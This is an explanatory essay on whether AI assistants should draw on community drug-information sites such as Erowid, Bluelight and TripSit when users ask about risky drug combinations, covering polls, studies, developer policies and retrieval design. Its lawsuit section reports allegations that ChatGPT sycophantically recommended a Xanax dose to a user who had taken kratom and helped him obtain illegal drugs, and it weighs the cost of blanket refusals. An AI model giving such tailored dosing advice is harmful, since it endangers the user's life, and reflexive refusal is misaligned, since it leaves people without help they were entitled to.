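# Should AI assistants rely on community drug-information sources for risky health questions?

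## Drug questions, community sources and the ways an assistant can answer

People ask AI assistants, meaning general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about the risks of drugs. They ask whether two substances are safe to mix, what a bad reaction means and how withdrawal will go. In a typical case, someone has taken one sedative and asks whether it is safe to add another. Official sources often have little information on these questions. Websites run by and for people who use drugs discuss them at great length, but their fact-checking ranges from careful to nonexistent. People disagree about whether an assistant should use these websites and, if so, how.

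Many people now ask chatbots health questions. KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Of those users, 65% gave speed as a major reason, 36% said they felt more comfortable looking things up privately, and 19% said they could not afford to see a clinician. In May, KFF (2026) polled a larger sample and found that 29% used AI this way at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. The figure for social media was 31%, and 36% of those who used it for health said a major reason was to learn from others with the same condition or similar experiences. Neither poll separates drug questions from other health questions.

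*Questions on Medicines, Alcohol, and Illicit Drug Interactions in the Finnish AddictionLink* gives some idea of what people want to know. It covers 1,267 drug-related questions sent to a Finnish counselling website, including 197 about interactions. Most of the interaction questions were about taking a medicine with an intoxicant, and the drugs that came up most were antidepressants, opioids, heart and blood pressure medicines, and benzodiazepines (sedatives such as Valium and Xanax). Among the people who gave their age, 26% were 25 or younger and 19% were 56 or older, so a question about adding a second sedative may come from a young person at a party or from an older person who drinks while taking a prescribed sedative.

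### Why the question is hard

The person asking has already swallowed one of the two sedatives, so time is short. Together, the drugs can slow breathing much more than either does alone. A falsely reassuring answer can kill, as can a long, hedged one that a drowsy reader gives up on.

Stigma limits whom people feel able to ask about drugs. Where a drug is illegal, telling a doctor about using it feels risky. Mooseder, Malik and colleagues (2022) point out in *Glowing Experience or Bad Trip?* that people may conceal their use even from survey researchers. Asking a chatbot seems to carry no such risk, although 77% of adults told KFF that they worry about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools.

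The person may also be wrong about what they took. *Accuracy of Patient‐Reported Exposure to New Psychoactive Substances and Other Illicit Drugs* (Nijmeijer, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared patients' accounts with blood tests in 2,044 Australian emergency presentations. The two matched completely in 14.3% of presentations, and in 74.5% the laboratory detected more drugs than the patient had named. Patients had named the sedative GHB in 77% of the presentations where the laboratory found it, but pharmaceutical benzodiazepines in only about 15%. They had named novel benzodiazepines, unlicensed drugs of the same class that are often found in counterfeit pills, in 31%. The study's registry takes only severe or unusual cases, so people with milder symptoms may well give better accounts, and some of these patients will have known what they took but not said so. In either case, an assistant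 has less information than the hospital because it has the person's account but no blood sample.

Drug checking, which is laboratory or kit testing of what a sample contains, can remove some of this doubt, but seldom in time. *Navigating through toxicological data* describes DrugsData, a testing programme that accepts anonymous samples by mail.

Official guidance is patchy even for licensed medicines. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* found 1,684 potential interactions across three clinical databases. Only 18.9% appeared in all three, and 110 were rated mild in one database and severe in another. *Concomitant Administration of Psychotropic and Prostate Cancer Drugs* reports that 43 psychotropic drugs were missing from Drugs.com, a free public database. Both papers concerned patients on prescribed treatment. The gaps are presumably wider for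 street drugs, and widest for new psychoactive substances (NPS), which act like controlled drugs but fall outside the international drug conventions. Because peer-reviewed guidelines were so scarce, *Best practices for first psychedelic experiences* compiles advice from people who have used psychedelics.

### Harm reduction and pharmacovigilance

Harm reduction is a public health approach that lowers the risks of drug use without requiring the person to stop. Examples include needle exchanges, naloxone (which reverses opioid overdose) and plain information about dangerous combinations. In the sedative question, the person has taken one drug and may take the other whatever anyone tells them, so under this approach a useful reply explains the danger, describes what failing breathing looks like and says when to call an ambulance. Critics usually object that such information makes drug use easier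 or more inviting.

Pharmacovigilance is the detection and assessment of harmful effects of drugs once people are using them. Clinical trials are too small and too short to catch rare harms, so agencies also collect reports of suspected reactions from clinicians, patients and manufacturers. They search these reports for signals, which are signs that a drug may cause an effect and still need to be checked. This system largely misses drugs sold outside pharmacies, because no manufacturer is required to report reactions to them. The earliest record of a problem with one of these drugs may be a series of posts on a website.

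The same posts can prompt an investigation and inform someone deciding whether to take a drug, but the two uses have different standards. If forty people describe seizures after taking a new drug, an investigator has good reason to look into it, but the posts do not establish that the drug causes seizures, or how often. Someone deciding whether to take the drug tonight cannot wait for the investigation and would reasonably want to hear about the posts. The honest course is to tell them about the posts and explain that they are a possible warning sign, not proof. This is harder than it sounds for an assistant that tends to write everything in the same confident tone.

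### Four kinds of source

The term "community sources" covers at least three kinds of material, which differ from one another almost as much as they differ from official sources.

| Kind of source | Who writes | Who checks | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum (Bluelight, drug subreddits) | Anyone who joins | Volunteer moderators, mainly for rule-breaking; other members, by replying | Constantly, though old posts stay up |
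| Archive of experience reports (Erowid's Experience Vaults) | One person, about their own experience | Trained volunteers, mainly for credibility and readability | New reports arrive steadily; old ones seldom change |
| Curated site (Erowid's substance pages, PsychonautWiki, TripSit's combination chart) | Editors, often volunteers | The editors, sometimes with outside experts | When an editor has time |
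| Official source (drug label, poison centre, health agency, clinical database) | Manufacturers, toxicologists, agency or database staff | Regulators or professional editors | By formal procedure, often slowly |

Forums are the fastest community source of drug information, but their advice is the least sorted. Russell Brown, writing for the New Zealand Drug Foundation, reported that about 100 volunteers moderated Bluelight, then the largest drug message board. Fire Erowid, who co-founded the drug-information site Erowid, told Brown that forums are among the first places where people discuss a new drug, but that the average user will not read 50 pages of a thread to work out whose advice to follow. Another of Brown's interviewees complained of commercial posts, including offers of free samples in return for favourable reviews.

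What people look for on forums is clearer from Soussan and Kjellgren (2014), in *Harm reduction and knowledge exchange*. They took the 20 longest recent threads about NPS from each of three international forums, 60 threads and 13,082 posts in all, and read every post. They sorted what they found into 51 topics and then into four themes:

- facts about the substance, including its identity, purity, legal status and toxicity
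- dosage and administration, including combinations
- effects as users experienced them, which was the most common theme
- support and safety, including warnings, withdrawal and help for people in trouble at that moment

The sedative question belongs under the last theme. Some users posted while intoxicated and frightened, asking whether anyone was online, and others talked them through it. Soussan and Kjellgren concluded that a concern for safety ran through the discussions as a whole. This is their interpretation of the threads, not a count, and users also discussed prices, vendors and where to buy in the same threads. They conceded that information might encourage use, but cited one earlier experiment in which exposure to drug information did not backfire, which is thin support for a general claim.

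They found the accuracy of single posts difficult to assess, because little reliable knowledge existed to compare them with, and they thought a forum's value lay in how later posts refine earlier ones. An assistant that takes one post out of a thread loses that refinement. Soussan and Kjellgren give the dates of both the first forum thread and the first report to the European Union's drug monitoring centre for 25 substances. The forum thread came first for 22 of them, sometimes by years and sometimes by a month. (They mention a single exception in the text, but their dates show that methylone and alpha-PVP both reached the centre first.) But a thread that looks prophetic in hindsight may have been one among hundreds at the time.

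Erowid, an American project that began in 1995, runs both an archive of experience reports and a curated site, and the two are easy to confuse. An experience report is one user's written account of taking a substance, usually with no laboratory check of what it was. Erowid's *Experience Report Reviewing* (2002) describes how volunteers review these reports. A first reviewer approves or rejects each submission, and an approved report is published immediately. A more senior reviewer must then agree before either decision becomes final. Reviewers reject reports that they believe are invented, that are too garbled to read, or that leave it unclear what the person took. Erowid acknowledges that it fact-checks these reports less than many of its other pages because they are subjective by definition.

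When a writer claims that a drug "gives you" some effect, editors change "you" to "me" so that the claim describes only that person's experience. An assistant undoes this edit if it summarises the report as a fact about the drug.

The archive has grown a great deal, but it has always had a backlog. By October 2002, Erowid had reviewed 10,719 reports and published 4,527 of them, with 6,797 more waiting. By November 2015, it had received over 100,000 and published over 24,000, according to its FAQ. According to Erowid's *Milestone* (2018), volunteers, who by then received about ten hours of training, broke the annual record with 4,671 reports in the first nine months of that year. Mooseder and colleagues, whose co-authors include Erowid staff, collected 36,711 published reports in early 2021 and put the share of submissions that are published at about 35%. The newest figure, 39,586 reports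 published up to May 2023, comes from *A novel method for quantitative analysis of subjective experience reports* (2024) by Noah, Shen and colleagues, who also worked with Erowid's founders. It covers only the 103 substances with at least 100 reports each. Erowid still warns contributors that review can take a year or more.

The archive is large but not representative. In Mooseder and colleagues' data, 79% of reports came from men, and the average experience dated from 2007, when the drug supply was very different. They could work out a dose for 87% of LSD reports but only 14% of cocaine reports, because writers left out the amount or gave it in "lines". Selecting reports for credibility and quality may also hide harm. In its 2002 account, Erowid used a report that mentions a hospital stay without verifiable details as an example of one unfit for normal display. The archive can show that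 an effect may be possible, but not how likely it is.

Staff write most of Erowid's substance pages from many sources, with help from experts, and intend them to be accurate, though some dosage information on uncommon drugs rests mainly on users' testimony. Erowid refuses to vouch for the site as a whole. It says readers must judge each page on its own merits, because the library holds peer-reviewed research alongside historical documents, fiction and satire, including a spoof recipe for LSD. Readers therefore learn very little from the words "according to Erowid" unless they know which kind of page the claim comes from. PsychonautWiki, a volunteer-written encyclopedia, and TripSit's chart, which rates pairs of drugs by danger, are more uniform. Curation of this sort means that someone has chosen and revised the text, but it does not guarantee accuracy, which can be measured separately.

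### Five things an assistant can do

An assistant can give its own answer to the sedative question, using what it learned in training without looking anything up. This is the fastest way to answer, and the sources are the hardest to trace. Training text from the web is likely to include forum posts and curated pages as well as drug labels, so community sources may shape the answer without the reader, or even the developer, being able to tell where.

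Citing means naming or linking a source beside the answer, whether or not the answer came from it. An assistant can write from memory and add a plausible link afterwards, and the result looks the same on screen as an answer that follows its source closely. In retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, software fetches passages from a set of sources, which somebody has to choose, and gives them to the model before it answers. Retrieval can also lead an assistant to use a source in a way that its publishers avoid. Erowid trains its volunteers not to give individuals specific advice that could help them commit a crime, and accepts that this limits the harm reduction it can offer. An assistant that fetches an Erowid page and applies it to one person's situation may be giving that kind of advice.

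Handing over, or deferring, means sending the person to a site, helpline, peer worker or clinician instead of answering the risky part. Refusal means declining to answer the risky part without sending the person anywhere else. The two can look alike in a transcript, but deferring gives the person another source of help, such as a poison centre to call.

A good reply may combine several of these courses. The assistant might retrieve the relevant entry from TripSit's chart, explain in its own words why the main danger is to breathing, link to the chart, decline to name an amount, and give the number of a poison centre. If it hands over or refuses one part of a question, it can still answer the rest.

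Choosing a source is separate from choosing how to use it. An assistant can cite, retrieve from or refer people to any of the four kinds of source, which gives twelve pairings, and an objection to one pairing often doesn't apply to another. The unreliability of single posts is a strong reason not to retrieve a forum post as fact. It is a weaker reason not to refer someone to a moderated forum for company through months of withdrawal, when they are looking for other people's experience. How an assistant uses a source matters for official sources too, because it can misread a drug label.

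## The case for the assistant answering in its own words

An assistant can answer the sedative question most quickly from what it learned in training. In *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* (Petrie-Flom Center, April 2026), Julia Etkin, a bioethics student at Harvard Medical School, and Vincent Joralemon, who directs a life sciences law centre at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that assistants should answer such questions. They take doctors as their model. An American doctor who prescribes heroin faces prosecution, but no federal law stops one from counselling a patient who uses it, and the American Society of Addiction Medicine recommends counselling on safer use. Etkin and Joralemon want assistants to give no help in obtaining illegal drugs but to share any information that could save a life.

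Other supporters, including lawyers who start from a pharmacist's duty to warn, have added to the argument. At its strongest, it has four premises:

1. People ask about drugs whatever rules an assistant follows, and many of them have already taken something.
2. If the assistant refuses, they keep looking, and what they find among friends, on social media or in forums is likely to be worse.
3. An assistant can reply at any hour and in most languages, and can fit its answer to what the person has said.
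4. Warning someone about a danger differs from helping them take drugs, and developers can train an assistant to do one without the other.

### People ask anyway

People almost certainly ask risky health questions. They wrote to the Finnish counselling site about drug interactions and posted on forums while intoxicated and frightened. Etkin and Joralemon add, without giving numbers, that poison centres and emergency departments report seeing patients who acted on a chatbot's advice about drug interactions.

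One argument for answering is that some people who ask are undecided, and a good answer will move more of them towards safety than towards harm, though this depends on what the answer says. The person in the sedative case has taken one drug and is still deciding about the other, so they could die if the assistant reassures them instead of clearly saying no. Supporters often go further and say that people who ask have already made up their minds, so information cannot tempt them. That argument is weaker, because if nothing the assistant writes can change what someone does, a warning is useless too.

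Supporters also cite needle exchanges and naloxone programmes, which reduce harm without evidence that they draw people into drug use. The comparison weakens the blanket claim that any safety advice encourages use. But an assistant supplies only text, while those programmes hand out clean needles and an antidote, often through trained staff who can see the person they are helping.

### Does refusal send people somewhere worse?

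Etkin and Joralemon call blanket refusal "an abdication that drives patients toward less reliable sources". They offer no data for this displacement argument, which combines three claims: that assistants refuse drug questions often enough to matter, that people who are refused look elsewhere, and that they end up with worse information than the assistant would have given them.

No published study appears to have measured how often the leading chatbots refuse such questions, where people go next, or whether they come to more harm than people who receive an answer. The indirect evidence is suggestive at best. KFF's respondents gave privacy and the cost of seeing a clinician as reasons for using AI, so some of them presumably would not go to a clinic after a refusal. They might open a forum, rephrase the question until the assistant answers, try another assistant, or decide against taking the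 second drug. Transcripts normally end at the refusal, so a researcher would have to follow people afterward to find out.

Even if people do turn to community sources, they are not obviously worse off. Someone the assistant refuses may get a better answer from TripSit's combination chart than the assistant would have written, or a much worse one from a single confident post in an old thread. The move is harmful only if the assistant is more accurate than the source people turn to. Researchers can measure whether it is, but supporters of having the assistant answer in its own words tend to assume so.

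The argument also counts only against refusing and, to some extent, against handing the person over to a phone service, because some people will not call. It does not favor an answer from memory over one built on retrieved passages, since both keep the person in the conversation. Etkin and Joralemon do not want the assistant to be a sole authority, and they want its replies to include referrals to addiction specialists and harm reduction services.

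### What an answer can fit

The case for the assistant answering in its own words rests more on speed and on fitting the answer to the person. TripSit's chart has one entry for each pair of drugs, so a student at a party and a retired person who drinks while taking a prescribed sedative see the same information. An assistant can ask which sedative the person took, when they took it, whether they have been drinking and whether anyone is with them. It can also explain a term, shorten the reply for someone who is struggling to read, or switch to another language. A forum can do some of this when the right members are online, but an assistant is available at any hour and can write about combinations that no editor has covered.

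This last ability is also a hazard, because the assistant can write just as fluently about things it knows nothing about. An answer tailored to a person's situation also depends on what they report, and in the Australian hospital data people often left out a drug. If someone says "I took one pill" and the pill contained two drugs, an assistant that reasons carefully from that report will give a precise answer about the wrong case. A good answer in the assistant's own words therefore has to allow for what the person has not mentioned, which brings it closer to the blunt warning on the chart.

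Readers may get little help in spotting this. Etkin and Joralemon report that the share of AI responses with medical disclaimers fell from an average of 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. A disclaimer does not correct bad advice, but when an assistant answers from memory and gives no source, a disclaimer is one of the few things that might prompt readers to check the answer.

Whether an assistant should remember earlier conversations is a harder problem. Memory can help it notice that someone is taking more of a drug, or taking it more often. Etkin and Joralemon oppose tracking individual users because fear of surveillance keeps people from seeking help, and they suggest that developers look at aggregate risk through periodic reporting. That would protect privacy but leave the assistant unable to see a pattern that a friend or regular pharmacist might notice.

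### Telling safety from instruction

Etkin and Joralemon want developers to train models to tell safety-seeking questions from facilitation-seeking ones, which aim at getting, making or using drugs. They give two extreme examples, treating an explanation of how to test a drug for fentanyl as a safety function and an explanation of how to make methamphetamine as a liability. They also point out that the same advice on psilocybin might support a state-licensed therapy in Portland but a federal crime in Boise, and that current models generally cannot adjust for location.

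The sedative question, "Can I take these together?", could come from someone who is worried or from someone who hopes for a stronger effect. The assistant can't reliably guess which, and for this question it mostly doesn't need to, because both people need to hear that the combination can stop their breathing and neither should get a recommended amount. It therefore makes more sense to control what goes into the answer than to guess the motive.

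OpenAI has moved its training in this direction, beginning with GPT-5. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (August 2025) explains that training based on refusals had pushed the model to either comply or decline. The newer method is meant to make the model as helpful as it can be within safety limits on its output, even when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI reports that this improved both safety and helpfulness, especially for questions with both harmless and harmful uses. However, the paper's opening example is about lighting fireworks, and the overall gain on such questions may not be as large for drug combinations.

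### What developers tell their models

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. Several rules in the October 2025 version by OpenAI (2025) bear on drug questions:

- The assistant should not give "detailed, actionable steps" for illicit or harmful activities. It may describe methamphetamine and its dangers but must not supply a recipe.
- It should refuse to help a user who indicates an illicit intent, even if it would have given someone else the same information. It may still offer neutral facts about the consequences, or suggest other resources, without shaming the person. If the intent is unclear, it should usually assume the best and should not ask.
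- It should try to prevent imminent harm, and avoid advice that could cause immediate injury if it were wrong.
- On medical matters it should inform people without giving the definitive advice that belongs to a licensed professional, and should say when to seek help.

Under these rules the assistant could explain the danger of adding a second sedative, describe the warning signs and urge the person to call for help. It could not sensibly recommend an amount. The rule on intent causes a problem when someone mentions that the pills came from a dealer. That fact is very useful, because the pills may be counterfeit, but it is also evidence of illegal use. A model that applies the rule too strictly will help that person less than it would help someone who didn't mention the dealer.

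Another of the 2025 rules allowed the assistant to translate, paraphrase or summarise text that a user pasted in, even if it would not have written that text itself. But it was not to correct instructions meant for a harmful or illicit activity. Read literally, this would let it summarise a forum post on how to take a drug and leave a dangerous mistake in place. The rule about imminent harm conflicts with this, and a sensible model would at least warn the reader, but it is unclear from the rules which one takes precedence.

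OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes allowing for foreseeable consequences, and care includes following professional norms and considering the circumstances of the people affected. An assistant could use these values to reach a good answer to the sedative question, but it would have to work out much of that answer itself.

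The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so offer little guidance on difficult cases. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI asks the model to point out overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, without substituting its own judgment for theirs. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might regret sending. The principle is harder to apply to someone who is already sedated, because the drug impairs their ability to reflect.

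Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec, as a set of principles and rules of action, with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. A model trained that way presumably relies more on its own sense of what a decent and knowledgeable person would tell the user. That could help in cases that no rule covers, but it makes the answer to any one drug question harder to predict from the constitution.

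OpenAI's usage policies, which bind its customers, are in tension with the case for answers tailored to the user. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, quotes a rule from October 2025 against using OpenAI's tools for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", without a professional's involvement. The firm thought that ChatGPT would go on answering medical questions as before and that the change was essentially an attempt to limit liability. If so, OpenAI disclaims in its policies the tailoring that makes an answer in the assistant's own words attractive. OpenAI revised the policies again on 20 November 2026, and its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists clearer requirements for high-stakes uses and clearer protections for children and teenagers among the changes.

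None of these documents records what the models do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### The death of Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. On 12 May 2026 his parents, Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court. They allege that ChatGPT coached their son into combining kratom (a herbal product with opioid-like effects), the sedative Xanax and alcohol, and that the combination killed him (Insurance Journal, *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose*, 2026).

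Nelson's parents say he began using ChatGPT in 2023 for homework and computer problems, and came to trust it. When he asked about drugs, it declined to help and warned him of the risks. They allege that this changed in 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, and that ChatGPT then discussed interactions and doses as a doctor would, told him how to get illegal drugs, and stored details of his drug use in its memory, which made its suggestions more personal. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) quotes the complaint as alleging that it helped him "choose his next drug" and offered to make playlists to set his mood. The parents also accuse OpenAI of deliberately removing safety measures to keep users engaged, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026).

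Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* (2026) describes two different kinds of exchange. In one that the parents include in their complaint, ChatGPT explained the dangers of taking cocaine, alcohol and diphenhydramine (the antihistamine in Benadryl) in quick succession, which is ordinary harm reduction. In another, it discussed his tolerance to kratom and advised him on tapering. A reviewer who saw only the first exchange might well have approved of it.

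On the night Nelson died, he told ChatGPT that kratom had made him nauseous. His parents allege that it suggested a specific dose of Xanax, unprompted, and mentioned that he could add Benadryl. Other accounts of the chat log differ on who raised Xanax first, reporting that Nelson asked whether it would help. They also report that ChatGPT warned him the combination was dangerous, then recommended a dose to take if his symptoms felt intense and offered to help further. His parents complain that it never told him the combination would probably kill him.

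Who raised Xanax first matters for judging how the model behaved, but the reply was bad either way. A warning followed by a dose can be more misleading than a dose alone, because the reader will assume the dose already accounts for the danger. The nausea may also have been a sign that the kratom was slowing his nervous system. A competent answer would have told him so, advised him not to take the Xanax, asked what else he had taken, and told him to contact a poison centre or call an ambulance. If he had not mentioned the alcohol, ChatGPT could have learned of it only by asking.

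OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care". He said today's safeguards are designed to identify distress, handle harmful requests safely and guide people to real-world help. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o in February 2026. In its statement, the company did not dispute that the conversations happened, and it did not say whether they caused the death.

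No ruling in the suit appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The death, the filing and OpenAI's statement are on record. The suit's claims about the reason for the 2024 change, OpenAI's motives and the advice's role in the death remain allegations, and the parents' lawyers chose the excerpts in the complaint. The suit also asks the court to pause ChatGPT Health, a service that lets people connect their medical records. The claims of defective design and failure to warn concern legal responsibility.

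The case is limited evidence about assistants answering in their own words. One death can't show how often such answers cause harm. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that 40 million people put healthcare questions to ChatGPT every day, and answers that keep people alive don't lead to lawsuits. The model involved was retired in February 2026, so the case also doesn't show how often current models make the same mistake. But if the parents' account is broadly right, the failure came through the features that supporters value most. ChatGPT answered at once, late at night, in a friendly tone, with knowledge of Nelson's habits, and fitted its reply to what he wanted. Engadget describes GPT-4o as notoriously sycophantic, meaning too ready to please its user, and a model like that tailors its answers by agreeing with the user.

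The case also fits badly with the simplest form of the displacement argument. By his parents' account, ChatGPT refused Nelson's questions about drugs, but he went on using it for other things, asked about drugs again, and eventually got answers. Someone like him who is refused may later get an answer from the same assistant after an update. That is a reason to keep the firm parts of an answer equally firm in each new version, and it gives little support to relying on refusal alone.

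In July 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI, alleging that dangerous and inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. The epilepsy suit is the closer parallel because a tapering schedule has to fit one patient, and a clinician who writes one can examine that patient and change the plan when it goes wrong.

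## The case for answering from reviewed sources

An assistant could answer a question about taking a second sedative from pages that a named person has read, approved and dated. It would still ask what the user has taken and explain the answer in plain words, but it would take any fact that could be fatal if wrong from a library that people maintain.

Tudor and Ezquerra-Romano argue for answering from reviewed sources in *Curated, Not Scraped*, an essay for Drug Science, an independent British scientific body. Both work for Substancy, which builds a drug-information chatbot of this kind called Drugbot, so they are arguing for the kind of product they make.

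They object to scraping, the automated collection of online text to train a chatbot or supply it with facts, and call it "a collection method, not an evidence standard". A scraped collection mixes excellent advice with old guidance, myths, jokes and marketing, and a chatbot can turn the mixture into replies that all sound equally calm. Drug information also goes out of date quickly. In 2024, the European Union's early warning system received reports of seven new synthetic opioids, all nitazenes, a very potent family. A page about counterfeit pills that was accurate before nitazenes spread may now leave out the main danger. People who are poor, homeless or afraid of the police post less, so scraped text contains less about the risks they face.

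Tudor and Ezquerra-Romano think information should shape advice only after someone has selected, checked, dated and attributed it, and reviewed it for a defined purpose. They also want a list of topics the system will not handle, a route to human help and continuing review. They think a system should count as credible only if its operators can show where its answers come from, who reviews them and what happens after a mistake.

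The best argument for answering from reviewed sources is that mistakes are easier to trace and correct. If an assistant answers from memory and gets a drug combination wrong, its developer can retrain it or add an instruction, but has no page to correct. If the assistant answers from a library of reviewed sources, an editor can find the faulty passage, fix it and see which other answers relied on it.

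The conclusion that general chatbots like ChatGPT cannot be used to answer drug questions is less convincing. People already ask them these questions, and a developer could have a general chatbot consult a reviewed library each time. How much that would help depends on what is in the library.

### Which sources belong in the library

Tudor and Ezquerra-Romano would include the experience of people who use drugs once experts have reviewed it. They argue that official systems can be slow or moralising and can leave practical questions unanswered, while users can have sophisticated knowledge. They give scraping a small role in horizon scanning, where software flags new slang or unexpected harms for a human reviewer.

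Review takes time. Forum threads usually preceded the first official report of the substances that Soussan and Kjellgren dated, and a library that waits for experts loses part of that lead. Review is also limited because an expert can judge whether a report is plausible but can't test a pill that someone swallowed last year. The library could reduce the delay by requiring less evidence for a warning than for a reassurance, since false alarms would lose it some trust but a false "low risk" could kill someone.

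Lawyers who reason from a pharmacist's duty to warn favour a narrower set of sources. They would include clinical databases, peer-reviewed literature and material from established harm reduction groups such as DanceSafe, and exclude scraped forum content. Professionals check most of the recommended material, and an identifiable publisher is responsible for it. But one recommended source, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of adverse events, consists of suspected reactions that the agency has not verified. It is useful for spotting possible drug risks but is a poor source of established facts.

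In practice, the two positions differ on whether a reviewer may take a claim from a forum before an established group has published it. Both would stop an assistant from repeating unreviewed forum posts. The narrower library also includes lived experience indirectly, because harm reduction groups learn much of what they know from people who use drugs.

The narrower library also needs a rule for conflicts between its sources. The multiple sclerosis study found that one clinical database may rate an interaction mild while another rates it severe. A cautious assistant would report the more severe rating and say that the sources disagree.

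The strictest position is that assistants should use only official sources. Few people seem to defend it outright, but a cautious institution could easily adopt it because one accountable body is then responsible for every sentence. The nearest working example is dib, a chatbot that Australia's Alcohol and Drug Foundation launched in May 2025. It draws only on the foundation's own website, according to TalkingDrugs' *Is There a Place for AI in Harm Reduction?* The foundation is a non-profit and its content covers harm reduction, so dib is stricter about its sources than about what it will discuss. The Australian Government's *Helping people access drug and alcohol information safely* describes how the foundation tested dib's answers against its own experts and had a clinical group review them, with people who have used drugs among its advisers.

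The main drawback of official sources is their gaps in coverage of illicit drugs. Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *HRIPBench*, encountered this problem when they built a library for testing assistants on harm reduction questions. They excluded Britain's National Health Service because they judged its content to be mainly about recovery from addiction. They included the government's drug information service, Talk to Frank, which profiles 48 substances. For combinations, they used TripSit's chart, which covers 261 pairs. Someone who has taken one sedative and is considering another needs to know the risks of combining them, which two separate official profiles may not cover.

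Wang and colleagues excluded Erowid because it held a lot of old content and Bluelight because its threads were too irregular for software to extract reliably. Neither reason shows that the information was wrong. It is reasonable to choose sources for a research dataset by how well software can process them, but a library built that way will favour charts and fact sheets over long discussions, which may contain the only descriptions of a new drug.

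People who set out to choose reputable sources can choose quite different ones:

| Library | Sources | Who chose or approved them |
|---|---|---|
| Drugbot (UK) | Crew 2000, Drugs and Me, Drug Science, Drugwatch, Exchange Supplies, PsychonautWiki, Reagent Tests UK, UCC Today and Wikipedia, plus pages its makers wrote | Substancy's curators and a team of drug treatment, harm reduction and health experts |
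| Wang and colleagues' test library | Drug Science, Drugs and Me, Talk to Frank, TripSit | The researchers |
| dib (Australia) | The Alcohol and Drug Foundation's website | The foundation and its advisers |

Drugbot's source list, as TalkingDrugs reported it around the launch, has only two sources in common with the test library, Drug Science and Drugs and Me. It also includes PsychonautWiki and Wikipedia, which volunteers write. Drugbot's makers say they check each page and host their own copy with permission from the page's creators. Hosting a copy keeps out bad edits made after that date but also misses later corrections, so the copy's date matters as much as which site it came from.

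### How retrieval works

Once the library exists, software has to find the few relevant paragraphs in it within a second or so. Wang and colleagues describe a typical system for doing this, built for drug information.

First, the software splits every page into passages. Wang and colleagues used passages of 250 tokens (words or parts of words), each overlapping the next by 25. Long passages can mix facts about unrelated drugs, while short ones can separate a dose from the warning that follows it. A model that receives the dose without the warning may write something dangerous. The overlap reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

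The software then searches the passages in two ways. One is dense retrieval, which searches by meaning. A model has already turned each passage into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same to the question, and the software looks for the closest matches. The question "Can I take another downer?" can then match a passage on combining depressants, even though the two share hardly any words.

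Exact-term search ranks passages by the words they share with the question, usually with a formula called BM25, which gives rare words more weight than common ones. Matching exact words matters for drugs because nearly identical names can refer to very different substances. Clonazolam, for example, is an unlicensed and much more potent relative of the licensed sedative clonazepam. Writers use the two names in similar sentences, so a search by meaning may treat them as closely related, while an exact-term search treats them as different words.

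Online shops have the same trouble with product codes. *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution* (2026) gives an example in which an exact-term search for the code "H-10AM5" puts the right record first and a near-identical one about fiftieth. Search by meaning sometimes ranks the near-identical one higher. In another of the paper's examples, exact matching wrongly ranked a record first because the words happened to match. A search for clonazolam could go wrong in the same way by returning a page about another drug that mentions it in passing. Exact matching also fails on misspellings and slang, which is a serious weakness when the person typing is sedated.

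Each search therefore finds some documents that the other misses. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners*, measured this on 3,986 biomedical questions. Exact-term search found 80.6% of the relevant documents in its first 200 results, search by meaning found about 83%, and the two combined found 99.3%. They estimate that about two-thirds of the questions depended on exact terms. The documents were research abstracts, and questions from worried drug users are probably messier.

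To merge the two lists, the software can't simply add the scores, because each search scores on its own scale. Reciprocal rank fusion uses only the positions. Each passage d gets

score(d) = sum of 1/(k + rank)

with one term for each search, where rank is the passage's position in that search's list and k is a constant, often 60. Suppose one passage comes 1st in the exact-term search and 4th in the search by meaning. Its score is 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.0320. A passage that comes 2nd in both scores 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.0323 and wins.

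The constant k keeps one search from deciding the result alone. If k were 0, the first passage would score higher, 1.25 to 1.00, but the second scores higher for any k above 2. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009) introduced the formula in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods* and chose 60 after a pilot. They found the exact choice "not critical", and the quality of the pilot results barely changed between 30 and 100.

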